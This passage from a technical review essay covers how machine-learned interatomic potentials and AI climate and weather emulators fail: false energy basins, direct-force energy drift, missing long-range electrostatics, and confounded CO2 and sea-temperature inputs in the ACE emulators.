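which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of configurations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and close to 1 if they barely overlap.

The first failure is kinetic trapping. The learned energy has a false basin, and a simulation that starts there needs time exponential in the number of atoms to escape. The learned Boltzmann distribution can still be accurate, so an impossibly long run would give the right answer. In the second failure, equilibrium mismatch, the learned Boltzmann distribution is itself wrong, and neither a longer run nor a different starting point helps. In both cases the total variation distance approaches 1 as the system grows.

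### How a false basin stays out of the loss

The simplest example is a crystal in which a spring holds each atom near its resting place. The $N$ atoms have $d = 3N$ coordinates. If we measure each coordinate in units of its typical thermal displacement, the energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2\,kT$, where $r$ is the distance of the whole configuration from rest. Since $r^2$ is a sum of $d$ terms that each average 1, $r$ is almost always close to $\sqrt d$.

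For 32 atoms, $d = 96$, and the probability that $r$ exceeds $2\sqrt d$ is below $10^{-33}$. No feasible training or test set would include such a configuration. An energy error of $100\,kT$ confined to that region would raise the mean squared error by less than $10^{-29}\,(kT)^2$. For a single atom, $d = 3$ and the probability is about 0.7%, so ordinary data would cover the region.

A region that the true crystal never visits can dominate the learned distribution. A region's probability depends on its volume as well as its energy, and in 96 dimensions doubling $r$ multiplies the available volume by $2^{96}$, or about $10^{29}$. The true crystal stays near rest only because its energy at $2\sqrt d$ is $1.5\,d\,kT$ higher, which makes each configuration there about $10^{63}$ times less likely. If the learned energy in this outer region is too low by about $2.4\,kT$ per atom, the two regions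 become equally likely. With a slightly larger error, the simulated crystal spends nearly all its time in the outer region once it reaches equilibrium.

At room temperature, $2.4\,kT$ is about 60 meV per atom. Good MLIPs can have average errors below 1 meV per atom on test data, but those tests don't measure errors in regions with no test configurations. Ananth and Yue construct a smooth well just beyond the typical region, wide enough that the energy surface never bends sharply, so a check for smoothness would not reveal it either.

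In the kinetic trapping example, the learned energy has a small basin around every training configuration. Two independent configurations of the crystal are typically $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, while each basin has a radius of only $0.16\sqrt d$, so a test configuration almost never falls inside one. The learned energy and forces are exactly right at every training configuration. Researchers often start a simulation from a training configuration, which here means starting at the center of a basin that traps it.

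### Twice the right frequency

Ananth and Yue illustrate trapping with a simulated crystal of 32 aluminium atoms at 300 K, each on its own spring. The properties of this model, called an Einstein crystal, can be calculated exactly. They added a second basin by hand, with springs four times as stiff, and started a simulation inside it. The trapped crystal vibrated at 12.5 terahertz (THz) instead of the correct 6.25 THz, because frequency grows with the square root of stiffness. Its atoms were displaced by about 1 ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) on average, a large distance when the nearest neighbours are under 3 Å apart. Its heat capacity was still correct, because the classical heat capacity of a spring does not depend on its stiffness, so a researcher who checked only that property would have missed the error.

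They also trained ordinary neural networks on a model of solid argon. With up to 96 atoms, the average squared displacement of the atoms was within about 1% of the exact value. With 128 atoms, it was 641 times too large, and the simulations from all four training runs had left the crystal structure, although the force errors on test data remained tiny. Raising the number of training configurations from 80,000 to 500,000 did not fix this. These networks had no built-in symmetry or locality, unlike the MLIPs that most researchers use, so the result does not show that a practical model of argon would fail this way.

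### Which constraints would exclude these failures?

Most MLIPs have some physics built in. They often derive the forces from a single energy function, which makes the forces conservative, meaning that they cannot create or destroy energy. Locality makes the total energy a sum of contributions from atoms that each depend only on their surroundings. Symmetry ensures that the energy stays the same when the material is rotated or when identical atoms swap labels. Ananth and Yue work out what these and other conditions guarantee:

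| Condition | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small average energy and force errors | Accuracy on typical configurations | There may be no equilibrium at all |
| Conservative forces, with an energy that rises far from the data | An equilibrium exists | It may be the wrong one, or take too long to reach |
| Locality and symmetry | Correct behaviour under rotation and relabelling | Small errors per atom can add up |
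| A lower bound on the learned energy everywhere, with accuracy on typical configurations | Nearly the right equilibrium | High barriers can trap a simulation |

Locality helps somewhat, because a model that computes energy from each atom's surroundings is less able to treat one rare configuration of the whole crystal differently from the rest. But if the atoms in a rival crystal structure have recognisably different surroundings, the model can be slightly wrong about every one of them. Suppose it underestimates the rival's energy by 1 meV per atom. At room temperature, this makes the rival about 3 times too likely in a 32-atom simulation and more than $10^{16}$ times too likely with 1,000 atoms. The error per atom is the same in both, so a test that reports only errors per atom would not reveal this difference.

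The missing condition is a lower bound on the learned energy that holds everywhere, including where there are no data. Suppose that $\hat V \ge V - \delta$ for every configuration, and that $\hat V \le V + \delta'$ on a set with probability at least $1 - \eta$ under the true distribution. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi, \pi) \le 1 - e^{-(\delta + \delta')/kT} + \eta.$$

The first requirement rules out deep false energy wells, and the second keeps the model from giving the real structure too little probability. This guarantee holds however much the model overestimates energies elsewhere, although a high enough barrier could still trap a simulation.

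The guarantee is hard to obtain because $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are errors in the total energy. To keep the distance below about 0.1 at room temperature, their sum must be less than 3 meV for the whole system, or 0.003 meV per atom for 1,000 atoms. Checking a lower bound everywhere would also require knowing the true energy everywhere. A weaker measure may still help. In the argon experiment, adding an energy wall that was zero near the training data and rose steeply beyond them reduced the 641-fold displacement error at 128 atoms to about 2%, although the wall did not satisfy the theorem.

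The theorems are worst-case results. They show that a harmful potential with a small loss exists, but not that training would find it. Ananth and Yue stress that the theorems do not imply that any particular MLIP fails. Simulations are needed to determine whether real models have comparable problems.

### Forces that create energy

The clearest evidence comes from models that predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. These models run two to three times faster because they don't have to differentiate the energy. But nothing then ensures that the forces do zero net work when the atoms return to where they started. Any net work artificially heats or cools the simulated material.

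Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, trained a conservative-force model and a direct-force model on the same data for liquid water. The direct model was faster, but its average force error was about 28% higher, at 24.8 meV/Å against 19.4. They then simulated isolated water, whose total energy should stay constant. The temperature fluctuated around its starting value with conservative forces, but rose by about 7 K per picosecond ($10^{-12}$ seconds) with direct forces. ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model that had not been trained on this data set, heated the water about ten times faster than that.

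A thermostat can remove the extra heat, but it causes other problems. A thermostat that acted strongly on each atom held the right temperature but slowed molecular diffusion about fivefold, which cancelled the gain in speed. A gentler one that controlled only the total kinetic energy kept ORB's average temperature within 1 K of the 300 K target. But the hydrogen atoms were 36 K too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 K too cold, and these errors nearly cancelled in the average.

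The most successful remedy was to run the simulation on direct forces and apply a correction from conservative forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took only about 20% longer than one with direct forces alone.

Even for conservative models, the size of a force error does not reliably predict how much it distorts a simulation. An error changes the energy only to the extent that it points along the atoms' motion. In *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated a boundary between lithium metal and a battery electrolyte twice, changing only the direction in which the atoms initially moved. After a quarter of a femtosecond, one run had an 11.6% larger maximum force error than the other but had gained 36.1% less spurious energy.

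### Atoms that come too close

Atoms repel each other strongly at short distances, but training sets contain few examples of this because real atoms rarely come so close. A model may therefore have a "hole" in its energy surface, where the energy falls as two atoms approach instead of rising. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a benchmark of physical behaviour, includes tests for such holes. One test compresses and stretches 1,000 crystals and counts how often the slope of the energy curve changes sign, which should happen once, at the crystal's natural volume. Most curves had the right general shape, with an average of 1.04 sign changes for MACE-MPA, the best model on this measure, and 1.32 for ORBv2, the worst.

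Many models that ranked highly on bulk crystals gave poor energy curves for two isolated atoms of the same element, which suggests that errors in individual interactions cancel out in a crystal. The benchmark also simulated heating disordered mixtures to 3,000 K and compressing them to 500 gigapascals, about five million times atmospheric pressure. ORBv2 and many earlier models could not sustain these conditions.

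Some recent MLIPs include a fixed repulsion between nearby atoms to prevent these false basins. Ananth and Yue point out that this does not give the lower bound their theorem needs, because a false basin can occur even when no atoms are close together.

### Comparison with real minerals

Most tests of MLIPs compare them with more DFT calculations. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) instead used measurements of about 1,500 minerals, including some at extreme temperatures and pressures and some with disordered atoms. They ran 50-picosecond simulations with six general-purpose models and counted a run as failed if it broke down or a predicted property was wrong by more than 100%.

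ORB and MatterSim completed every run, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of the minerals. Small energy and force errors at the start of a run were a poor predictor of whether it would remain stable. The four most stable models had average density errors of up to about 10%, compared with the 2–3% that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable. These averages exclude failed runs, so they make the less stable models look better than they are.

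Stability did not ensure accuracy on other properties. ORB's errors exceeded 80% on elastic constants, which measure how strongly a material resists being stretched or sheared. These constants depend on how forces change as the material deforms, and a model that predicts forces directly has no consistent energy function to determine that change. But UMA, trained on about 500 million structures, also had an average error of 79% for Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness. More data had improved stability more than accuracy.

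Some of the disagreement with experiment comes from DFT, which is an approximation. On a subset of ten minerals, the models' average density error was 5.2%, compared with 2.5% for DFT. But for the stiffness of calcite under shear, the models were off by 189% and DFT by 2%, so the models had failed to match the predictions of the method they were trained on.

### Missing long-range forces at the surface of water

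Assuming that atoms interact only locally can cause errors. In most MLIPs, each atom's energy depends only on atoms within a cutoff, often about 6 Å, although passing information between neighbours can extend this range. Electric forces reach much further. A short-range model is therefore misspecified, because no setting of its weights can represent a force between atoms beyond its range.

Local models leave out the forces from distant charges. This hardly matters in the middle of a liquid, where those forces pull in all directions and nearly cancel, but at the surface they don't cancel. Niblett, Galib and Limmer (2021), in *Learning intermolecular forces at liquid-vapor interfaces*, found that local models reproduce some properties of the surface but typically fail on those that depend on the unbalanced forces.

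Water molecules have a positive and a negative end, and those at the surface tend to line up. Deeper molecules cancel the resulting electric field, so the interior has no overall alignment. *Latent Ewald summation for machine learning of long-range interactions* (2024) reports simulations of a layer of water surrounded by vapour, using models trained on 500 DFT configurations of the same kind of surface. In a short-range model, the alignment extended into the interior, but models with long-range forces recovered the correct pattern.

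*False Metallization in Short-Ranged Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Parker, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary tests can easily miss this. The team trained a short-range and a long-range version of MACE, a widely used MLIP, on the same simulations of water on copper. The two versions had similar errors on validation data and gave almost identical density profiles for the water. But in the short-range simulation, the molecules often lined up across the whole layer, creating large voltages. According to DFT, the water in about 26% of the sampled structures would conduct electricity like a metal, compared with a negligible share in simulations run with DFT itself.

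The problem grows with the size of the system. In layers of water about 15 Å thick with vacuum on both sides, the short-range and long-range models behaved alike. In thicker layers, distant molecules in the short-range model pointed in independent directions, so their combined polarity behaved like a random walk and fluctuated more with every layer added. In the long-range model, the fluctuations levelled off. Testing only a small system would therefore not reveal this failure. A longer range and more varied training data improved the short-range model's results for the original copper system, but not once the water layer was thicker.

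The error also depends on the direction of the electric field. Thakur, Dhattarwal and Remsing (2026), in *Dielectric Response of Short and Long Range Models of Nonuniform Liquids*, simulated water between two walls and calculated how it weakens the field. A short-range MLIP trained on bulk water was nearly right for fields parallel to the walls but qualitatively wrong for fields perpendicular to them.

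Researchers disagree about how often long-range forces need to be added explicitly. The 2024 review *Atomistic Simulations of Water and Aqueous Systems with Machine Learning Potentials* describes a purely local model that could be applied to the surface of water, although adding long-range forces improved it. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) report in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* that short-range models with a large enough cutoff now pass some tests meant to require long-range charge effects.

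Kim and Cheng (2025), in *Long-range electrostatics for machine learning interatomic potentials is easier than we thought*, describe a repair that adds little to the running time. A network assigns each atom a charge based on its surroundings, and the method adds the standard electrical energy between those charges. The network learns the charges from ordinary energy and force data. The repair is incomplete because a charge that depends only on nearby atoms does not respond to distant ones. Baldwin, Batatia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Space of Self-Consistent Electrostatic Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, also point out that some defects in semiconductors can hold different amounts of charge, so a model that receives only the positions of the atoms cannot determine which charge state such a defect is in.

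### The case for fewer constraints

Despite these failures, some researchers argue for building less physics into the models. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials*, appeal to the "bitter lesson" from other areas of machine learning, that general methods with more data and computing power eventually outperform those with built-in knowledge. Constraints can make a network harder to train and slower to run, and a large model may learn the same rules from examples.

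The best evidence for this view concerns rotation. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals, it scored 0.924 out of 1, against 0.925 for the best constrained model. It also had the lowest error of the compared models on a test of crystal vibrations. A smaller version trained on molecules had lower energy errors than the strongest constrained model in the comparison on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five, and it balanced accuracy and speed well.

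They also estimate which symmetries a model can learn by counting how many transformed copies of an example would cover the possibilities. Rotations need about 20,000 copies, which a large data set can roughly supply. Swapping the labels of 30 neighbouring atoms would need about $10^{32}$, so almost every model builds that symmetry in. They know of no simple way to generate such copies for energy conservation. Users can reduce rotational errors afterwards by averaging predictions over many orientations, but checking whether forces conserve energy takes far more computation.

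Even researchers who favour relaxing rotational symmetry are therefore cautious about direct forces. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues used them to speed up the first stage of training, then switched to conservative forces. They recommend conservative models for calculating vibrations. Creed and colleagues cite a newer direct-force model, Orb-v3, that matches constrained models on some such properties, so the disadvantage may shrink as models improve.

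Learned symmetry may also weaken on structures unlike the training data. In *MLIP Arena*, the ORB models' rotational errors grew as structures became less like those in a standard training set. Energy drift in direct-force models grew in the same way, and their simulations moved towards increasingly unfamiliar structures as they ran. Models that derived forces from an energy showed little sign of either trend.

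Unconstrained models have performed well mostly at predicting energies and forces, finding stable structures and calculating vibrations around them. These tasks involve configurations close to the training data or to an energy minimum, so they do not test whether a long simulation samples the right distribution. Building in rotational symmetry would not guarantee correct sampling either, since Ananth and Yue's equilibrium mismatch can occur in models that have it.

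## What happens when the training data never separate two causes?

A learned potential can go wrong on arrangements of atoms that its training data never covered. A model can also go wrong on inputs whose values are all familiar, if they occur in a new combination. Suppose that an output $y$ depends on two inputs, $s$ and $c$, which always have the same value in the training data:

$$y = a s + b c,$$
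$$s = c \;\Rightarrow\; y = (a + b)\,s.$$

The data determine $a + b$ but neither weight alone. If the true weights are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a model with both weights at 0.5 fits perfectly, and so does one with $a = -0.2$ and $b = 1.2$. If $s$ then rises by 4 while $c$ stays fixed, the true output rises by 4, but the model with equal weights predicts a rise of 2, and the model with $a = -0.2$ predicts a fall of 0.8.

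More data of the same kind would not help, as with the early case counts in an epidemic. Training does not find the right weights either, because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. Since the inputs are equal, both weights always change by the same amount, and $a - b$ keeps its random initial value.

Sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide (CO2) are a real example of two causes that training data can fail to separate. They have risen together for decades because CO2 traps heat and the ocean slowly absorbs that heat.

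### A climate emulator that did well on familiar climates

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes a second version that takes sea surface temperature and CO2 as inputs and can simulate about 1,500 years in a day. After each step, this version applies hard constraints through correction formulas that keep the total mass of dry air fixed, balance the moisture budget, and remove negative values of quantities such as rainfall.

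One copy of ACE2 was trained on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based model developed at a US government laboratory. The simulations covered the weather since 1940 and used observed sea temperatures and CO2. Over a ten-year test period, this copy's errors in average climate were typically only 1.1 to 1.5 times the natural variation between SHiELD runs.

In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) then connected the emulator to a "slab" ocean, a single layer of water that warms or cools as heat flows in or out. They trained it on SHiELD's climates with one, two and four times the recent CO2 concentration, each after the ocean had adjusted. In a climate with triple the CO2, which was not in the training data, the emulator's error in average surface temperature was 74% lower than that of a coarser version of SHiELD.

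This test is less demanding than it looks, because the sea in the tripled-CO2 climate had also warmed by the matching amount. In the example above, the test adds a new point where $s = c$, and every pair of weights with the right sum passes it.

### Moving one input alone

Physics gives clear expectations for what each input should do by itself. Air over the ocean exchanges heat with the water and stays close to the water's temperature, so when the ocean warms, warmer and moister air carries the warming to land. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) points out that physics-based models reproduce the historical warming near the surface from sea temperatures even with CO2 held at its pre-industrial level. Extra CO2 without any ocean warming has little immediate effect on air near the surface, but it quickly cools the stratosphere, the layer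 above most of the weather.

Watt-Meyer and colleagues first saw a problem when they held CO2 at its 1940 level and let the sea warm as it actually had. ACE2 correctly stopped cooling the stratosphere, but it also lost much of the warming near the surface. They suggested running SHiELD with CO2 and sea temperature varied separately and adding the results to the training data.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, did this and documented how the earlier versions failed. Given observed sea temperatures and CO2 fixed at its 1979 level, the version trained on recent history warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. When they warmed the sea by 4 K everywhere but left CO2 at historical levels, it predicted that the land would cool.

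The slab-ocean version, ACE2-SOM, failed when CO2 suddenly quadrupled. Its atmosphere jumped almost immediately towards the climate that SHiELD reaches only after the ocean has warmed. The stratosphere finished adjusting in under 15 days, compared with about 60 in SHiELD, and the lower atmosphere took about 90 days instead of years.

The 2024 study had already found that this jump broke the conservation of energy, because the air gained heat and moisture without a matching inflow of energy. The ocean warmed at about the right rate, but only because large errors in the heat flows cancelled each other. The infrared radiation leaving the sea surface, for example, was 5 to 10 watts per square metre too high. The surface would have had to be roughly 0.9 to 1.7 K too warm to emit that much extra, and its temperature error was never that large.

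In a simpler test that isolates the false dependence, Clark and colleagues held the atmosphere and surface fixed and changed only the CO2 input. The infrared radiation that the surface emits depends on the surface's temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but ACE2-SOM's prediction changed. Its prediction for sunlight reflected to space correctly barely changed. But copies trained from other random seeds got this wrong, so the chosen copy was probably right by chance.

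They also tried training on a simulation in which CO2 rose by 2% a year. This replaced three concentrations with a continuous range, but the predicted response to a sudden quadrupling was no better. The sea still warmed as CO2 rose, so the new data did not separate the effects of the two.

### Nine simulations with random CO2

To separate the inputs, Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year simulations with SHiELD. In each, the whole sea surface warmed steadily by 1 K per year, while CO2 followed

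$$X(t) = 2^{n(t)} X_0.$$

Every 30 days they set CO2 to $2^n X_0$, drawing a new $n$ at random between $-2$ and $2$. The central value $X_0$ was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration, with three simulations for each. CO2 could be anywhere from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times as high, whatever the sea temperature. They used powers of two because the heating effect of CO2 grows roughly with the logarithm of its concentration. The 30-day interval gives the stratosphere time to mostly settle after each change.

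These histories are impossible for the Earth, but they contain the missing information. In the example, observing $y$ at $s = 1, c = 1$ and at $s = 1, c = 2$ gives $a + b$ and $a + 2b$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $b$.

The new emulator was trained on 90 years of simulation, split equally among recent history, settled climates and the random-CO2 runs. Its two predecessors had used about 132 and 120 years, and each had worked in only one setting. The new model roughly matched each predecessor in its own setting and also passed the tests they had failed. With the sea 4 K warmer, its predicted change in near-surface air temperature had a global root-mean-square error of only 0.22 K relative to SHiELD's.

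After a sudden quadrupling of CO2, the emulator tracked SHiELD through the full ten-year adjustment. It also reproduced a drop in reflected sunlight during the first week. In SHiELD, that drop happens mainly because there are fewer clouds, but the emulator has no variable for clouds.

It was less reliable over very long periods. Clark and colleagues ran it for 1,000 years in each of four steady climates, and in one of them the simulation changed abruptly in year 506. Water in the stratosphere fell to nearly zero within a year, and the global near-surface temperature then rose 1.6 K in about eight years. ACE2-SOM had been stable in all four climates. Further tests suggested that neither the random-CO2 data nor the new energy constraint was the main cause, but the cause is unknown.

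### Was it the data or the energy constraint?

The new emulator also differed from its predecessors in other ways. It had a modified architecture, a different loss, and a hard constraint on the atmosphere's total energy. After each six-hour step, this constraint requires

$$\frac{\Delta E}{\Delta t} = F + H_0,$$

where $E$ is the energy in the atmosphere per square metre and $F$ is the predicted net inflow of energy. The constant $H_0$, 1.13 watts per square metre, is needed because SHiELD itself gains a little energy that its known sources don't explain. If the two sides differ, the corrector adds the same temperature change everywhere to balance them.

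To find out what had made the difference, Clark and colleagues trained models with and without the random-CO2 data, and with and without the energy constraint. They trained each of the four combinations from two random starts. Models without the random-CO2 data received extra years of the older kinds, so all eight had the same amount. These were the results for a sudden quadrupling of CO2:

| Training data | Without energy constraint | With energy constraint |
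|---|---|---|
| Recent history and settled climates | Adjusts too fast, though more slowly than ACE2-SOM | Slower still, but too fast |
| The same, plus random-CO2 runs | Matches SHiELD and nearly conserves energy | Matches SHiELD and balances the energy budget exactly |

The energy constraint therefore helped only when the training data were inadequate. Even with the constraint, the model trained without random-CO2 data had not reached the right climate after ten years. Once those data were included, the model nearly conserved energy with or without the constraint.

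This makes sense because the network also predicts the energy flows in $F$. If these are wrong, the corrector balances the budget using the wrong numbers. A single global temperature adjustment also cannot fix errors that vary from place to place, and the energy equation does not provide the missing information about the separate effects of CO2 and sea temperature.

### How the moisture rule distorted rainfall

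Enforcing the moisture budget had an unwanted effect on ACE2-SOM. Averaged over the globe, the water in the air, $W$, can change only through evaporation, $E_v$, and precipitation, $P$:

$$\frac{\Delta W}{\Delta t} = E_v - P.$$

ACE enforces this by rescaling rainfall. Suppose 3.3 mm of water evaporates in a day, close to the global average, and the network predicts 1 mm more water in the air. The corrector then sets average rainfall to 2.3 mm, whatever the network predicted for rainfall.

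Something similar happened when Clark and colleagues quadrupled CO2. ACE2-SOM's atmosphere moved rapidly towards a warmer and wetter climate, and its water content rose by almost 10 mm in 90 days. Evaporation increased far less, so the corrector cut rainfall. Precipitation initially fell by almost 1 mm per day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD. A short-term drop is physically correct, so a researcher who checked only its direction could have mistaken this for a real, if exaggerated, response. The moisture budget balanced throughout, even though the error in the air's water content had also caused an error in rainfall.

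Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* that the predicted response depends on which quantity the corrector changes. They added the same moisture law to an earlier version of ACE by rescaling either rainfall or evaporation. Under quadrupled CO2, both versions predicted the wrong size of response, and the version that rescaled evaporation also predicted the wrong direction.

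### Calculating the effect of CO2 instead of learning it

Mahesh and colleagues' main experiment does not require the network to learn what CO2 does. Their version of ACE has no CO2 input and was trained on a physics-based model with greenhouse gases fixed at 2010 levels. At every six-hour step, a separate physics program calculates the additional heating from extra CO2, and they add it to ACE's temperatures. For quadrupled CO2, this heating is only about 0.1 K per day in the lower atmosphere, much less than the ordinary weather changes in the training data.

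Extra CO2 should reduce rainfall in the first few weeks, before the ocean warms. The air loses heat by radiation and regains most of it when water vapour condenses into rain. CO2 slows the heat loss, so less condensation is needed to balance it.

The standard ACE architecture predicted more rain instead. Mahesh and colleagues suspect another misleading correlation. The tropics are both warmer and rainier than the rest of the world, and the network uses information from the whole globe to predict rain at each location, so it may have learned that warmer air means more rain. They made it predict rainfall and evaporation at each location from only the air in a three-by-three patch of grid cells, and added a local network to help predict the other variables. Trained on the same data, the modified emulator got both the direction and the size of the global rainfall response about right for CO2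 levels from half to eight times the 2010 value. They had chosen the design using two years of results with quadrupled CO2, but none from the other changed levels.

So a better architecture can sometimes replace new training data, at least for this response. But these simulations lasted only one month and used fixed sea temperatures. Clark and colleagues point out that nobody has shown the method works over long periods with an ocean that responds, and that it omits the heating effect of rapid changes in clouds. It is also slower, because the two radiation calculations take about 16 seconds per step on a CPU, while the emulator takes 0.35 seconds on a GPU.

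### Testing an emulator's response to a push

Mahesh and colleagues also devised a test that needs no radiation program. They heat the lower atmosphere at a steady rate and cool the stratosphere at the same rate, which roughly imitates extra CO2. For each 1 K per day of heating, the atmosphere gains about 84 watts per square metre overall. In their simulations, evaporated water carries about 81% of the heat that the surface supplies to the air by evaporation and direct warming. If this share stays the same, changes in rainfall must offset 81% of the extra heating:

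$$\frac{0.81 \times 84\ \text{W/m}^2}{2.26 \times 10^6\ \text{J/kg}} \approx 2.6\ \text{mm per day}.$$

The denominator is the heat released when a kilogram of water vapour condenses. If all the water also freezes, the answer is about 2.3 mm, so the emulator's change in rainfall should lie between the values with and without freezing. The change falls outside this range in the standard ACE but within it in the modified version.

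Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, argues for a more general test. Researchers cannot try every possible disturbance, but they can give one variable $x_j$ a small push at time zero and measure how the average of another variable $x_k$ changes later:

$$R_{kj}(t) = \lim_{\delta x_j(0) \to 0} \frac{\delta \langle x_k(t) \rangle}{\delta x_j(0)}.$$

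The angle brackets mean an average over many runs. For small disturbances, adding up these responses predicts the effect of any pattern of forcing over time. In the example at the start of this section, the responses to $s$ and $c$ are $a$ and $b$, the two numbers that the training data did not determine. Falasca also recommends measuring changes in the variance, because a model can get the average response right but the spread wrong.

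*Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) had also applied a test of this kind to *ACE2*. It examined three versions of ACE, including one trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. According to Falasca, when the sea was warmed one region at a time, the ERA5-trained version did not give quantitatively correct changes in the planet's energy balance. He notes that later work addressed this particular problem, but doubts that a general-purpose emulator will respond reliably to every kind of disturbance.

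Falasca trained neural models on a small simulated system to see whether enough data would solve the problem. When a model was given every variable, it learned both the system's normal behaviour and its responses to disturbances. When some variables were hidden, success depended on which ones the model was given and how it represented the effects of the rest. Observations of the real climate always leave out some variables.

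### Learning from a single observed history

Clark and colleagues could create the data they needed because their emulator imitates another model, SHiELD. The 0.22 K error measures agreement with SHiELD, so the emulator inherits any errors in how SHiELD represents the real climate. The emulator also leaves out other influences, such as methane and aerosols, and its sea ice doesn't respond to warming. An emulator trained on observations has only one history to learn from, because nobody can rerun the past 50 years with random CO2 levels.

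One response is to remove CO2 from the inputs. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIMIP Phase 1*, which compared eight AI climate models trained on ERA5. They were concerned that a model could use the steady rise of CO2 as a clock and memorise when events such as major El Niños occurred. Most of the models matched the average historical climate in ERA5 more closely than a conventional physics-based model did, though they had also been trained on ERA5.

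The models' predictions diverged when the sea was 2 K or 4 K warmer. NeuralGCM-HRD, which combines physical equations with learned components, and DLESyM, which is fully learned, roughly agreed with the physics-based model that land would warm more than the ocean. Two others predicted warming, but not the extra warming over land. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 implausibly predicted that land would cool. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that most AI climate models that step forward in time train on forecast errors over a few days, so their training gives little direct information about how land responds to a warmer sea.

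ACE2.1's result shows that confusion between CO2 and sea temperature within the model cannot fully explain the earlier land cooling, because ACE2.1 had no CO2 input. The random-CO2 simulations also warmed the sea uniformly by up to 5 K, much like the 4 K test. The ablation added random CO2 and uniform warming together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement on that test came from separating the inputs and how much from training on uniform warming. The quadrupled-CO2 test gives clearer evidence because it does not impose any warming on the sea.

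Removing CO2 also made the historical trend harder to learn. An earlier ACE2 with CO2 as an input had reproduced the warming in ERA5, but ACE2.1 underestimated it. Yermakov and colleagues tried to correct this by hiding up to 20 randomly chosen inputs at each training step, to keep the model from relying too heavily on any one of them. They also expressed temperatures as differences from the global average surface temperature. Of two models that both used these relative temperatures, the one trained with hidden inputs underestimated the 2015–2024 warming trend by 0.18 K per decade, compared with 0.28 for the one trained without them. Hiding inputs also improved most other variables, although the total water in the air drifted further from ERA5.

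Hiding inputs cannot replace data that separate two causes. If a model in the opening example is sometimes given only $s$, it learns $y = (a + b)s$ for those cases, and if it is given only $c$, it learns $y = (a + b)c$. When it is given both, any pair of weights that sums to $a + b$ still fits.

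## Do accurate AI weather models need the physics they miss?

Incomplete training data caused the ACE climate emulators to make wrong predictions about warming, but it may be one reason AI weather models forecast so well. These weather models lack the butterfly effect, a basic property of the atmosphere, and versions that come closer to reproducing it forecast worse. Whether the omission matters depends on what people use the model for.

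### Training and scoring

An AI weather model takes the state of the global atmosphere (temperature, wind, humidity and the heights of surfaces of equal pressure) and predicts the state one step later:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = \mathrm{NN}_\theta\bigl(x(t)\bigr).$$

The step $\Delta t$ is usually 6 to 24 hours, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The training pairs come from about 40 years of reanalysis, usually ERA5, and training often minimises the average absolute or squared error. Longer forecasts chain many steps, as with ACE.

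A common score uses the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about 5.5 km up. Let $a_i$ be the actual departure from the normal height for that date at grid point $i$, $\hat a_i$ the forecast departure, and $w_i$ a weight for the area that the point represents. The anomaly correlation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat a_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i \hat a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i a_i^2}}.$$

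A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists conventionally call a forecast skilful while its score stays above 0.6. The score mostly reflects large weather systems.

Many newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, which gives a probability $F(z)$ that the temperature will be at most $z$. If the actual temperature is $y$, the continuous ranked probability score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

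where the bracket term is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

The usual benchmark is the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared its ensemble with two AI ensembles on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS (a measure of forecast error) 25% lower than ECMWF's, and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, had one 17% lower. A standard statistical correction improved ECMWF's score by 14%. Results for wind are less consistent. In *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), two other AI ensembles scored almost 20% worse than ECMWF's on wind two days ahead.

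AI models also do well on tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examines three AI ensembles on 178 of these storms and reports that the two operational models improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. AI models may still struggle with rare storm behaviour. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted storm tracks better overall than physics-based models but did worse when a storm turned suddenly.

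### The missing butterfly effect

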